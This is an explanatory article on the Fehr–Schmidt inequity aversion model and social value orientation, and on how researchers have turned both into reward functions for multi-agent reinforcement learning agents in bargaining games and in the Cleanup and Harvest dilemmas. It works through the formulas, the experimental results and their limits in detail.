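# What survives when the Fehr–Schmidt and social value orientation models are built into learning agents

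## The two models of human fairness and what a learning agent needs

The Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion and social value orientation (SVO) are two standard accounts of how people weigh their own payoff against other people's. Economists built the Fehr–Schmidt model in the late 1990s to explain why people in laboratory games turn down money or give it away. Social psychologists had studied SVO since the late 1960s, mostly to measure how much people differ in their concern for others. Both describe distributional preferences, which depend only on the final split of payoffs and not on how or why it came about. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, have since turned both models into reward functions with the same names.

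The Fehr–Schmidt and social value orientation formulas summarise choices that people make once, between a few options, when they can see the payoffs. A learning agent gets one of these formulas as its goal, then spends thousands of steps learning which behaviour scores well on it. Judging how much of the original models survives this change requires a fairly exact idea of what the formulas contain and what a learning algorithm does with them.

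### The Fehr–Schmidt model

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) starts from experimental results that are hard to reconcile. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum of money, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both players with nothing. A selfish responder should accept any positive offer, but real responders often reject small ones, and in almost every study the vast majority of offers are between 40% and 50% of the sum. In competitive market experiments, however, people settle on extremely unequal outcomes within a few rounds. Cooperation experiments also produce results that are hard to reconcile. Under some conditions most people free-ride, yet cooperation holds up once players can punish free-riders, even though punishing costs money and a selfish player would never do it.

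Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people are selfish, others dislike unequal outcomes enough to pay to reduce them, and the rules of the game determine which type drives the result. Competition, for instance, can leave a fair-minded person with no way to make the outcome fairer. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be irrational or to change their preferences from one game to the next.

For player i in a group of n, with x standing for money payoffs, the utility function is:

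Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · [1/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · [1/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players j. The xᵢ on its own is plain self-interest. The alpha term averages, over the other players, how far i is behind each of them, and charges i for it at the rate alpha. This is disadvantageous inequity aversion, often nicknamed envy. The beta term charges i in the same way for being ahead, which is advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt. The "max" switches off whichever comparison doesn't apply.

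Suppose three players earn 10, 16 and 4, and the one with 10 has an alpha of 0.8 and a beta of 0.4. That player is 6 behind one player and 6 ahead of the other, so the utility is 10 − 0.8 × 6/2 − 0.4 × 6/2 = 6.4. Dividing by n − 1, here 2, keeps the comparisons from outweighing the player's own payoff as the group grows. The comparisons are also self-centred, so inequality among the others doesn't count. A player with 10 gets the same utility whether the other two earn 16 each or 12 and 20.

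Fehr and Schmidt restricted alpha to be at least as large as beta, and beta to be at least 0 and less than 1. They based the first restriction on a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, in which subjects ranked outcomes for themselves and a comparison person. The subjects strongly disliked having less than the other person. Many also disliked having more, but this effect seemed significantly weaker.

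Fehr and Schmidt capped beta because of what a high value would imply. Someone who is ahead and throws away a dollar loses the dollar but also shrinks the gap by a dollar, for a net change of −1 + β. At a beta of 1 the person is indifferent to throwing the dollar away, and above 1 they would prefer to, even though nobody receives it. Fehr and Schmidt found this very implausible. Giving the dollar to the other player closes the gap by two dollars, so a person with a beta of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping it and handing it over. The floor at 0 is more a matter of convenience. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which would mean a negative beta, but such people had virtually no effect on the equilibrium in the games they were studying. Alpha has no ceiling. A person with an alpha of 4 will give up a dollar to take $1.25 away from someone who is ahead, and they thought that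 some experimental subjects do have values that high.

Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that their model of inequity aversion actually measures inequality. What people regard as equitable depends on a reference outcome and on whom they compare themselves with, and both are empirical questions. Equality seemed the natural guess in the laboratory, because subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. If those conditions change, for example because one player earns the money through work, it's no longer obvious that the formula describes fairness. Fehr and Schmidt also agreed that intentions matter, but left them out because the available theory of intentions was much harder to apply and covered only two-player games.

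### Social value orientation

SVO began with a measurement problem. Someone who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may be greedy, or may expect the other player to defect. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock got around this with the decomposed game, in which one person alone chooses the payoffs for both. For example, the person might choose between 85 for each and 100 for themselves with 50 for a stranger. Someone who chooses 85 for each gives up 15 so that the stranger gains 35, and a belief about what the stranger will do can't explain that choice.

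In 1973 Griesinger and Livingston gave these choices a geometry. Their model has a single parameter for a person's motivation, the relative weight on the person's own outcome and the other player's, and earlier categories such as "competitive" turn out to be particular values of it. With one's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, the parameter becomes an angle θ:

U = cos(θ) × own outcome + sin(θ) × other's outcome

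At 0° the person cares only about their own outcome. At 45° they weigh both outcomes equally and so maximise the joint total, and at 90° they care only about the other person's outcome. At negative angles they count the other's gain as a loss, and at −45° they care only about how far their own outcome exceeds the other's.

Liebrand (1984), in *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour*, studied how such preferences affect behaviour in a group dilemma and devised the ring measure to detect them. The respondent makes 24 choices between neighbouring points on a circle in the plane. These choices add up to an arrow, and its direction is the person's angle.

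*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) presents a slider measure that needs only six primary items. Each item is a line of possible splits between two endpoints, and the respondent marks the split they prefer. To get a score, the researcher averages the six amounts for the respondent and the six for the other person, subtracts 50 from each average, divides the other person's result by the respondent's, and takes the arctangent. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary people, one who always wants the most equal split and one who always wants the largest total.

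| Item | Endpoints (self, other) | Equality seeker | Joint-gain maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (85, 85) to (85, 15) | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | (85, 15) to (100, 50) | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | (50, 100) to (85, 85) | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | (50, 100) to (85, 15) | 63, 68 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | (100, 50) to (50, 100) | 75, 75 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | (100, 50) to (85, 85) | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| Average | | 82.2, 74.7 | 80, 80 |
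| Average minus 50 | | 32.2, 24.7 | 30, 30 |
| Angle | | 37.5° | 45° |

(The paper form has nine points on each line, and on item 4 the closest to an equal split is 63 and 68.)

The joint-gain maximiser's and the equality seeker's answers differ on only one item. Also, every point on item 5 has the same total, so the joint-gain maximiser has no reason to prefer the middle and can score anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91° depending on the point marked. The equality seeker's score falls inside that range, so the angle alone can't distinguish these two people, although they want different things.

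The slider score is also different from the θ of the weight formula, though both are angles. A perfect altruist, whose θ is 90°, scores 61.39° on the slider because the six lines cover only part of the plane. The mismatch is worse at the selfish end. A person who strictly follows the weight formula always chooses one end of a line unless indifferent, so everyone with a θ between 0° and about 22° gives the same six answers and scores 7.82°. Setting an agent's θ to 20° therefore does not make it comparable to humans who score 20° on the slider.

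The slider seems reliable. Murphy and colleagues tested it on 56 people at a European university, of whom 46 took it twice. It put 89% of those 46 in the same category both times, and their two angles correlated at 0.915. The figures for the ring measure were 68% and 0.599. The slider's two sittings were one week apart and the ring's were two, which favours the slider somewhat, but *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent test on 88 students over a longer interval, also found it the most reliable of three measures. A person's angle predicts only weakly what they will do in a social dilemma, where each individual gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Among 100 other people who took the slider and then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the angle correlated with cooperation at 0.239, or roughly 6% of the variance.

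### One weight or two

For two players, both models come down to a weight on the other person's payoff. A little algebra on the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives:

- when ahead: U = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff
- when behind: U = (1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff

SVO gives the other person's payoff the same weight whoever is ahead, while in the Fehr–Schmidt model that weight changes sign when a person falls behind. A Fehr–Schmidt person therefore has two SVO angles and switches between them at the point of equality. With a beta of 0.6 and an alpha of 1, the person behaves as if at 56° when ahead and at −27° when behind.

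When this person divides 10 with a stranger, they give the stranger 5. With a beta above 0.5, they gain by giving until the shares are equal, after which the weight on the stranger's payoff turns negative. The same person rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 in an ultimatum game, since accepting yields 2 − 1 × 6 = −4 and rejecting yields 0. No single angle produces both choices. Someone fixed at 56° would accept the 2, because they value the proposer's 8, and would give away all 10 as the divider. An angle of −27° would lead them to reject the 2, but also to give nothing when dividing.

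Fehr and Charness (2023) make this argument against SVO in general terms in *Social Preferences*, a survey that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in 2025. They argue that SVO treats a person as either benevolent or envious, although the same people are often both, depending on the situation. They add that SVO measures, including the slider, cannot identify inequality aversion in the Fehr–Schmidt sense, so they leave these measures out of their review of the evidence.

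This criticism seems a bit too strong, because Murphy and colleagues designed nine secondary slider items to separate equality seekers from joint-gain maximisers. One item offers choices along a line from (100, 50) to (70, 100). An equality seeker picks about 81 each, for a total of roughly 162, while a joint-gain maximiser picks (70, 100), for a total of 170. Averaging over the items gives an index from 0 (pure equality seeking) to 1 (pure joint-gain maximising). Among the 79 people who had answered prosocially throughout, the answers were well spread out, with the largest cluster, 29%, at joint-gain maximising. It is unclear which side had the majority, because Murphy and colleagues report that 54% were closer to inequality aversion but also give a median of 0.571, which would put more than half closer to joint-gain maximising.

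So the secondary items do measure something that the angle misses, but they can't measure alpha. All nine lines slope downwards, so a person who is behind can move towards equality only by also taking more money, and envy and greed lead to the same answer. The six primary items can't measure alpha either, so two people with the same beta would mark the same points on all fifteen items even if one had an alpha of 0 and the other an alpha of 4. The secondary items can, in principle, bracket a person's beta. On the line from (100, 50) to (70, 100), for example, people prefer an equal split to keeping the lead only if their beta is above 3/8, and this cut-off ranges from 1/6 to 5/6 across the nine items. Fehr and Charness are therefore right about alpha, which makes people reject offers and punish, but too pessimistic about beta, which makes them share.

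To detect envy, a researcher needs choices in which reducing the payoff of someone who is ahead costs the chooser money. Fehr and Charness therefore want to observe choices along both rising lines, where the two people's payoffs increase together, and falling lines, where one person gains as the other loses. *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach* (Kerschbamer, 2013) derives a two-person test from general principles. The test sorts people into types that cover those of both economics and social psychology, without assuming a particular formula for their preferences.

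The sign convention for alpha also differs between papers. In the 1999 paper, a positive alpha means that a person dislikes being behind. Fehr and Charness use alpha for the weight on the other's payoff when behind, so the same dislike is a negative alpha, and an average estimate of −0.43 in their survey corresponds to +0.43 in the original notation. A positive alpha in their version means being generous even to people who are better off. Beta means the same thing in both. Reinforcement-learning textbooks often use alpha for something unrelated, the learning rate.

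### From a formula to a reward

To be used in reinforcement learning, a theory of fairness only has to supply one number per agent per time step. The usual setting is a Markov game. At each step every agent picks an action, the state of the environment changes, and each agent receives its own reward. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent learns by adjusting its policy, through trial and error, to raise the expected discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At a γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

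The extrinsic reward is the reward that the environment gives the agent. The designer can add an intrinsic reward, an extra term that the agent learns from but that doesn't come from the environment, and use it to build in the human models. To build an inequity-averse agent, the designer subtracts alpha and beta penalties from the agent's extrinsic reward. To build an agent with an SVO, the designer can train it on a weighted sum of its own and the others' rewards. The learning algorithm needn't change.

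The formula serves a different purpose in a learning agent. For Fehr and Schmidt, alpha was a hypothesis about people, and it would have been wrong if responders had happily accepted tiny offers. In an agent, alpha is a setting, so no behaviour can show that an agent built with an alpha of 5 doesn't have that alpha. The model's restrictions were also claims about which preferences people plausibly have, but a programmer can ignore them and set beta to 2 or give every agent the same parameters. When such agents cooperate, that is evidence about what this reward produces in this environment, but it doesn't show whether people cooperate for the same reason.

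The Fehr–Schmidt formula is also hard to apply over time. Its x is what a player takes home at the end of a game, whereas a Markov game gives rewards throughout. Suppose two agents take turns getting a reward of 1 for 100 steps, so that each ends up with 50. Let alpha be 1 and beta 0.5. Applied to the totals, the formula finds no inequality and gives each agent a utility of 50. Applied at every step, it gives an agent 0.5 on each of its 50 good steps and −1 on each of its 50 bad ones, for a total of −25. Perfect turn-taking then scores worse than neither agent getting anything. The designer therefore has to decide over what period the agents compare themselves, which the 1999 theory doesn't specify because it only considers final payoffs. The weight form of SVO avoids this problem because it is linear, so weighting each step and then adding up gives the same result as adding up and then weighting.

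In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt analysed, everyone knew how everyone's choices turned into money, so they could work out the distribution that any combination of choices would produce. The slider shows both amounts directly. A learning agent typically starts without this information. It has to discover which actions lead to which rewards while the other agents are changing their own behaviour, and it can compare rewards only if the designer includes the others' rewards in its observations or at least in its training signal. Its behaviour therefore depends on both the preference it was built with and what it has learned so far. An agent that accepts every low offer might have an alpha of zero, or it might have a high alpha but not yet have refused often enough to learn that refusing scores better.

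## Inequity-averse learners in bargaining games

The most direct approach is to give very simple learners the Fehr–Schmidt formula and have them play the ultimatum game, one of the games the formula was meant to explain. *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) did this with groups of 2 to 100 agents. The game suits the formula because each round ends with the division of a known sum, so agents can compare payoffs once, at the end, and nobody has to choose a comparison period. The theory also makes exact predictions, so it is easy to check whether a learner has found the behaviour that its utility function rewards.

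### What the formula predicts

Let the sum be 1 and let s be the responder's share. A responder who accepts less than half ends up 1 − 2s behind the proposer, for a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives 0. The responder therefore accepts only if

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The responder's acceptance threshold is 25% of the sum for an alpha of 0.5, 33% for an alpha of 1 and 44% for an alpha of 4. It stays below 50% however envious the responder is. Responders always accept more than half, because they could restore equality only by destroying the whole sum, and with a beta below 1 they prefer to keep their share.

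The proposer's utility is (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s), which rearranges to (1 − β) − (1 − 2β)s. Every increase in the offer s lowers this utility if β is below 0.5, and raises it until the shares are equal if β is above 0.5. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, a person should therefore give nothing or exactly half.

Real dictators often give something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt took this as a sign that a non-negligible fraction of people have a nonlinear aversion to being ahead. If the penalty grows with the square of the gap, for example, an intermediate gift can be best. A dictator whose utility from giving a share s is (1 − s) − 0.5(1 − 2s)² gives 25%. Fehr and Schmidt kept the linear form because it was simple and still explained a lot, and the learning agents use it too.

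In the ultimatum game, a proposer with a beta below 0.5 offers only the responder's threshold, the smallest share the responder will accept. A proposer who doesn't know the threshold must weigh a larger share against a higher risk of rejection, which is how the theory accounts for rejections. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt compiled, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum and only 3.8% were below 20%. A responder needs an alpha of at least 2 to reject every offer below 40%, so offers this high suggest that proposers either have a high beta or worry that the responder is very envious.

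### How a learning automaton adjusts its demand

The agents in the 2008 experiments are continuous action learning automata, which learn a single number, here the amount to demand. Each automaton keeps a bell curve over possible demands. The mean μ is its current best guess, and the standard deviation σ sets how widely it explores. A round works as follows:

1. The automaton draws a random demand x from the curve.
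2. The game runs twice, once with μ and once with x.
3. The Fehr–Schmidt formula turns both sets of payoffs into utilities. If any agent's utility is negative, that agent rejects the division and everyone gets 0.
4. The automaton moves μ towards x if x scored higher, and away from x if it scored lower.
5. It widens the curve if a distant draw did well or a nearby draw did badly, and narrows it otherwise. A constant pull also shrinks the curve over time.

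The rule for step 4 is

μ ← μ + λ · [u(x) − u(μ)]/σ · (x − μ)/σ

with a learning rate λ of 0.05. Suppose a proposer with a beta of 0.3 starts by demanding 50 out of 100, with a σ of 5, and draws 54. Demanding 50 gives a utility of 50, and demanding 54 gives 54 − 0.3 × 8 = 51.6. The mean rises by 0.05 × 1.6/5 × 4/5, or about 0.013. Thousands of such steps push the demand up until the responder starts to refuse.

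The method assumes a smooth utility function, but the proposer's utility in the ultimatum game is discontinuous. Against a responder with an alpha of 0.6, this proposer's utility rises to about 59 at a demand of 72.7, then drops to 0. Near this threshold, the update rule can divide a large difference in utility by a very small σ, and de Jong and colleagues saw the mean jump to around minus one million. Above the threshold, both demands yield a utility of 0, so the automaton learns nothing.

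The designers fixed the first problem by capping the size of the steps, and the second by treating the lower demand as better whenever both score 0. The second fix imposes a bargaining rule that makes agents back down after a deadlock, whatever their alpha and beta.

### What the learners converged to

In the main experiments, the agents divided 100 for 10,000 rounds, starting from an equal split. De Jong and colleagues repeated most set-ups 1,000 times. Every agent had an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3, except in one set-up with a beta of 0.7. In the two-player ultimatum game, only the proposer learned, and the responder rejected any offer that gave it a utility below 0. With more players, the agents took portions one after another and the last one got whatever remained.

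The agents also played the Nash bargaining game, in which all players state their claims at the same time and get nothing if the claims exceed the total. De Jong and colleagues added a second stage in which any agent could reject the resulting division. When n players divide the whole sum, the smallest share the worst-off agent will accept is α/(αn + n − 1), by the same algebra as before.

| Game | Players | Can agents reject? | Prediction | Average learned payoffs |
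|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, beta 0.7 | 2 | no | 50 / 50 | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| Ultimatum | 2 | no | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Ultimatum | 2 | yes | 72.7 / 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |
| Ultimatum | 3 | yes | at least 15.8 each | 41 / 41 / 18 |
| Ultimatum | 4 | yes | at least 11.1 each | 29 / 29 / 29 / 13 |
| Nash bargaining | 2 | yes | at least 27.3 each | 48.2 / 48.2 |
| Nash bargaining | 10 | yes | at least 4 each | 9.8 each |

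The first two rows are really dictator games and reproduce the all-or-nothing rule. In the third row, the proposer finds the responder's threshold almost exactly, which shows that the algorithm works.

De Jong and colleagues cite an average human offer of about 40%, with 16% of offers refused. An offer of 27.7% is well below that average. *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, a survey by de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck from the same year, describes the match with human behaviour as more qualitative than quantitative, and suggests estimating alpha and beta from a few test games with the people concerned.

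Better parameters would fix the average but probably not the refusals, which in the theory require a proposer who is unsure of the responder's threshold. These agents all have the same parameters, and the proposer plays thousands of rounds against one responder whose threshold never changes. De Jong and colleagues expected that giving each agent its own alpha and beta would change little, which seems right for a proposer that keeps the same partner. A proposer that met a different stranger in every round would be much closer to the human situation.

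Beta also has no effect on the offer in the third row. A completely selfish proposer, with a beta of 0, would learn to make the same offer, since any beta below 0.5 leads to the threshold. All the fairness comes from the responder's threat. De Jong and Tuyls (2010), in *Human-inspired computational fairness*, treat this as an advantage and call such agents "just fair enough", because they could maximise their profit against people without being more generous than necessary. Doing so again requires estimating the other side's parameters, and the model also assumes that agents know each other's rewards.

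With three players, the first agent could have taken more than 60 without provoking a refusal, yet it ended up with 41, the same as the second. De Jong and colleagues say this restraint makes the agent more human, but they explain it by the timing of the agents' demands, not by fairness. The first two agents raise their demands at the same time, and the third starts refusing before either demands more than the other. A beta of 0.3 gives the first agent no reason to leave money for the second. There were also no human data on this version of the game for comparison.

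The Nash bargaining results look the most like human play, since people also usually split evenly. The theory is less specific here, because any division that gives both agents at least 27.3 is stable, and the two agents never rejected one. Yet when they started from an unequal split, they ended up near an even one. A plausible reason is that the formula affects how fast they learn. An agent that is behind gains 1 + α = 1.6 in utility for each extra unit it claims, while an agent that is ahead gains only 1 − β = 0.7, so the one behind tends to raise its claim faster. Runs with α and β set to zero would test this explanation, but the 2008 experiments don't include any.

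The learners were also somewhat fragile. In the two-player Nash game, they never maintained a valid solution until de Jong and colleagues added the two fixes. With 100 agents and the original settings, they maintained one in 81% of ultimatum runs and 45% of Nash runs. They reached 100% only after the learning rate and the minimum σ were cut tenfold. Without a starting division that everyone accepted, they got stuck or, with the concession rule, learned to ask for nothing.

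A follow-up study, *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008), dropped the Fehr–Schmidt utility. Up to 10,000 automata played in pairs to split 10 units, each using a single number as both its offer and the minimum it would accept. Without intervention, the agents drifted to the lowest possible offer. Game theory predicts the same outcome for selfish players, but de Jong and colleagues attribute it to the learning rule, which lowers demands more easily than it raises them.

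They then made a third of the population fixed "examples" that always offered 4.5 and refused anything less. The other agents still settled at around 2 unless they could replace stingy partners. When they could, they learned to offer 4.5 and generally reached agreement in more than 80% of games. An offer of 45% is closer to human behaviour than anything the inequity-averse proposer learned under threat of refusal, but only because the designers chose that number for the examples. The agents learned the local norm, and would have learned a different one just as readily.

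### Priority awareness

Some judgements about fairness don't fit any values of alpha and beta. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* describes one that De Jong and colleagues found while designing a system for fetching goods in storage facilities. They asked 50 staff and students where a robot should wait between two pickup points, A and B, to keep all customers satisfied when 60% of them want the item at A. Waiting at A minimises the average delay, and waiting in the middle equalises the delays. But 45 of the 50 put the robot between A and the middle, which favoured the larger group without ignoring the smaller one.

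A second survey, with 160 usable responses, used ultimatum games with imaginary money. When €10 was at stake, the average offer was about 45% to an equally wealthy player, 30% to one who was ten times richer and 65% to one who was ten times poorer. The Fehr–Schmidt formula cannot produce the 65% offer, because offering more than half costs the proposer money and also puts them behind. Adding each player's wealth to the payoffs would make the predicted offer too large, because a rich proposer with a beta above 0.5 would still be ahead after giving away the entire €10 and so would give it all.

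The offers also fell as the sum grew, to about 25%, 15% and 45% for €100,000. In the formula the acceptance threshold is a fixed share of any sum, so de Jong and colleagues concluded that people's alpha and beta shrink as the stakes rise. This is weaker evidence than the effect of wealth, because people may not divide a hypothetical €100,000 as they would real money. In the Indonesian experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite, where subjects bargained over three months' income in real money, 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50% of the sum, compared with 66% when the sum was a fifth as large.

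De Jong and colleagues proposed a model called priority awareness, in which extra information about the parties changes what counts as an equal division. Each agent i has a priority pᵢ and a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the priority matters to that agent. The agent then evaluates a perceived payoff instead of the actual one:

perceived xᵢ = (wᵢ/pᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) · xᵢ

The rest of the Fehr–Schmidt formula stays the same. A high priority makes a given payoff feel smaller, so the agent can receive more before the division seems unequal. If two players have priorities of 1 and 4 and both weights are 1, they perceive a 20–80 division as equal, and a proposer may well offer more than half. When all priorities are 1, the model reduces to ordinary inequity aversion.

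The model also seems to fit the robot survey. With the pickup points 2 units apart, priorities of 0.6 and 0.4 and full weights, it puts the robot 0.6 units from A, which was the most common answer. But this match depends on an arbitrary choice. De Jong and colleagues in effect define a customer's payoff as 4 minus the delay, and if it were 5 minus the delay, the same priorities would put the robot 0.4 units from A. Adding a constant to everyone's payoff doesn't change the gaps in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, but it does change where the model puts the robot once each payoff is divided by a priority.

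A bigger limitation is that the model doesn't explain where priorities come from. De Jong and colleagues assume that each agent has one true priority and that everyone knows it. Someone therefore has to decide how much more a poorer player, or one who earned the money, should get before the formula is useful. De Jong and colleagues expected learners to still converge with perceived payoffs, but noted that using four parameters per agent instead of two makes it much harder to calculate what the agents should learn.

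Priorities don't account for intentions either. The survey also covers experiments in which people reject the same low offer less often when the proposer had no moderate alternative, even though the parties and payoffs are the same.

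## Inequity aversion as a running comparison of rewards in Cleanup and Harvest

In most Markov games, agents get their rewards at different steps, so there is no obvious moment to compare them, unlike in a bargaining game, where learners can compare payoffs at the end of each round. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) had each agent compare running totals of everyone's recent rewards, applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula to those totals at every step. Several later studies use this method as their starting point.

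The team at the AI company DeepMind wanted to explain how groups cooperate in intertemporal social dilemmas, such as sharing a fishery, where selfish behaviour benefits the individual immediately but harms the group later. They built two such dilemmas, Cleanup and Harvest, as simple video games. Five agents move around a grid, and each sees only the 15 × 15 squares around it. Agents earn rewards only by eating apples, which are worth 1 each.

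### The rules of the two games

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a river elsewhere on the map is reasonably clean. Waste builds up until it covers 40% of the river, at which point no apples grow. Each episode starts in this state. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but cleaning earns nothing and keeps them away from the field. Every agent would therefore prefer to eat while others clean, but there are no apples to eat unless some agents clean.

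Harvest requires restraint instead of work. An apple can grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance per step is 0.5% with one apple within two squares, 2% with two and 5% with three or more. If agents strip a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group does best if everyone leaves some apples.

In both games an agent can also fine another one by hitting it with a beam. A hit lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss changes neither.

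### Smoothed rewards

If agents compared their rewards one step at a time, they would incur a penalty whenever they didn't eat in unison. Hughes and colleagues therefore give each agent i a smoothed reward eᵢ, in which older rewards gradually fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ is the extrinsic reward, γ is the discount factor and λ is another setting that controls the fading. The agent then learns from a subjective reward:

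uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − αᵢ · [1/(n − 1)] · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − βᵢ · [1/(n − 1)] · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

This is the static Fehr–Schmidt formula, except that the inequity terms compare smoothed rewards. The first term is the agent's own reward at the current step. Each agent also observes everyone's smoothed reward at every step.

The original paper and the conference version by Hughes and colleagues both misprint the last term, putting agent j's smoothed reward where agent i's should be. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula correctly. The 2018 appendix also swaps the letters, using alpha for guilt and beta for envy.

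Hughes and colleagues don't state their values of γ and λ. The closest guide is *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, using the same two games. It uses a discount factor of 0.99 and a decay factor, the product γλ, of 0.975, so a reward loses half its weight in about 27 steps. These values are only illustrative, since the original experiments may have used others.

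Smoothing partly fixes the problem with turn-taking. When two agents alternated in getting a reward of 1 for 100 steps, comparing their rewards afresh at every step gave each a score of −25. Comparing smoothed rewards instead, with the same alpha and beta and a decay factor of 0.975, gives the agent that goes first a score of about 16 and the other about 7. Taking turns now scores better than getting nothing, but the comparison still penalizes both agents heavily, the second more than the first, even though their total rewards are equal.

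### What smoothing does to alpha and beta

Smoothing also changes what the parameters mean. Consider an agent that is ahead of everyone and will stay there. If it eats an apple, its smoothed reward rises by 1 now, by γλ at the next step, by (γλ)² at the step after that, and so on. At each of these steps it pays beta times the increase. Since it discounts every later step by another factor of γ, the total cost of the apple is

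β + β(γ²λ) + β(γ²λ)² + … = β / (1 − γ²λ)

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05. These values look consistent with Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions. But with the settings from Wang and colleagues, a beta of 0.05 produces a penalty of 0.05/0.03475, or about 1.44, for an apple worth 1. With a slightly shorter memory (a λ of 0.975 and hence a decay factor of 0.965), the penalty would still be 1.13.

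The table shows how much the result depends on the decay factor when the discount factor is 0.99. The effective alpha is how much envy adds to the value of an apple for an agent that stays behind everyone else.

| Decay factor γλ | Steps until a reward loses half its weight | Effective beta, if beta is 0.05 | Effective alpha, if alpha is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | – | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.891 (Demir and colleagues) | 6 | 0.42 | 42 |
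| 0.975 (Wang and colleagues) | 27 | 1.44 | 144 |

The numbers grow because the agent gets the apple once but is penalized for being ahead at every step until the apple has faded from the smoothed reward. Multiplying the smoothed reward by 1 − γλ would turn it into a moving average and lower the effective beta in the last row to about 0.04.

With an effective beta above 1, an agent that is ahead of everyone does better by leaving an apple uneaten, even if nobody else ever gets it. Fehr and Schmidt capped beta to rule out this behaviour. But in a group of five, an agent that stays ahead of two others and behind two incurs half the guilt penalty, 0.72, so it still gains from eating.

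*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) found that guilty agents do sometimes stop eating. It reran the Hughes agent in Cleanup with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. Tuning therefore settled on weak penalties, with a beta of 0.03 for groups of three and seven. If these agents had the same decay factor as Wang and colleagues' agents, their effective beta would be 0.86, just inside the limit.

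### Single occasions or totals

Older rewards fade, so the order in which agents earn rewards affects how unequal those rewards seem. Suppose A eats one apple at step 0, B eats one at step 10, and neither eats again. Their totals are equal, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula would apply no inequality penalty to either agent.

With a decay factor of 0.975, A is ahead for the first ten steps, and its lead shrinks from 1 to 0.80. At step 10, B's smoothed reward jumps to 1 while A's has faded to 0.78, so A falls behind by 0.22 and stays behind as the gap slowly closes. Without discounting, the gaps add up to 8.9 in each phase. With an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05, A receives a total penalty of 0.45 for being ahead and then 45 for being behind. B receives the same penalties in the opposite order.

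Smoothing makes this case worse. If the agents compared rewards at each step separately, A would incur the beta penalty once and the alpha penalty once, for a total of 5.05. A fading total evens out differences in timing when rewards come often, as in turn-taking, but it turns an isolated reward into a long-lasting gap.

*Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed* (Exley and Kessler, 2024) provides the closest evidence on whether people would see any inequality here. It studied decisions in which a payoff had several components. Even when the components were tokens worth one cent and two cents, people sometimes applied their fairness preferences to one component instead of to everyone's overall payoff, and the framing affected which component they chose. This makes a comparison narrower than total payoffs less artificial than it looks. But these were components of a single decision rather than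 occasions spread over time, so the finding doesn't show whether someone who got their apple first would feel guilty and then envious, or whether a past advantage would fade by 2.5% per step.

The period over which agents compare rewards affects which of them give up reward for the others. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a game called Escape Room, in which three of five agents must each give up 1 unit of reward to pull a lever, opening a door so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The smoothed rewards that the agents compare reset to zero each episode. Inequity-averse agents learned to open the door, but the same three pulled the lever and the same two left every time. The split can be fair only across episodes, and the agents had no memory of earlier ones.

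Mohamed and colleagues then added a record of average returns over past episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent that had been ahead. This worked in all eight runs of their inequity-averse learner with five agents. The worst-off agent went from losing 1 per episode to gaining about 1.3, and every agent left the room in at least a quarter of the episodes. The group's total fell from 17 to 13 because the agents shared the role without coordinating turns. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, and exactly three pulled it 18% of the time, as expected if they chose independently.

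### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, an algorithm that learns both a policy and an estimate of future reward. Purely selfish A3C agents failed to cooperate in either game. The team then tested guilt and envy separately, and each helped mainly in one game.

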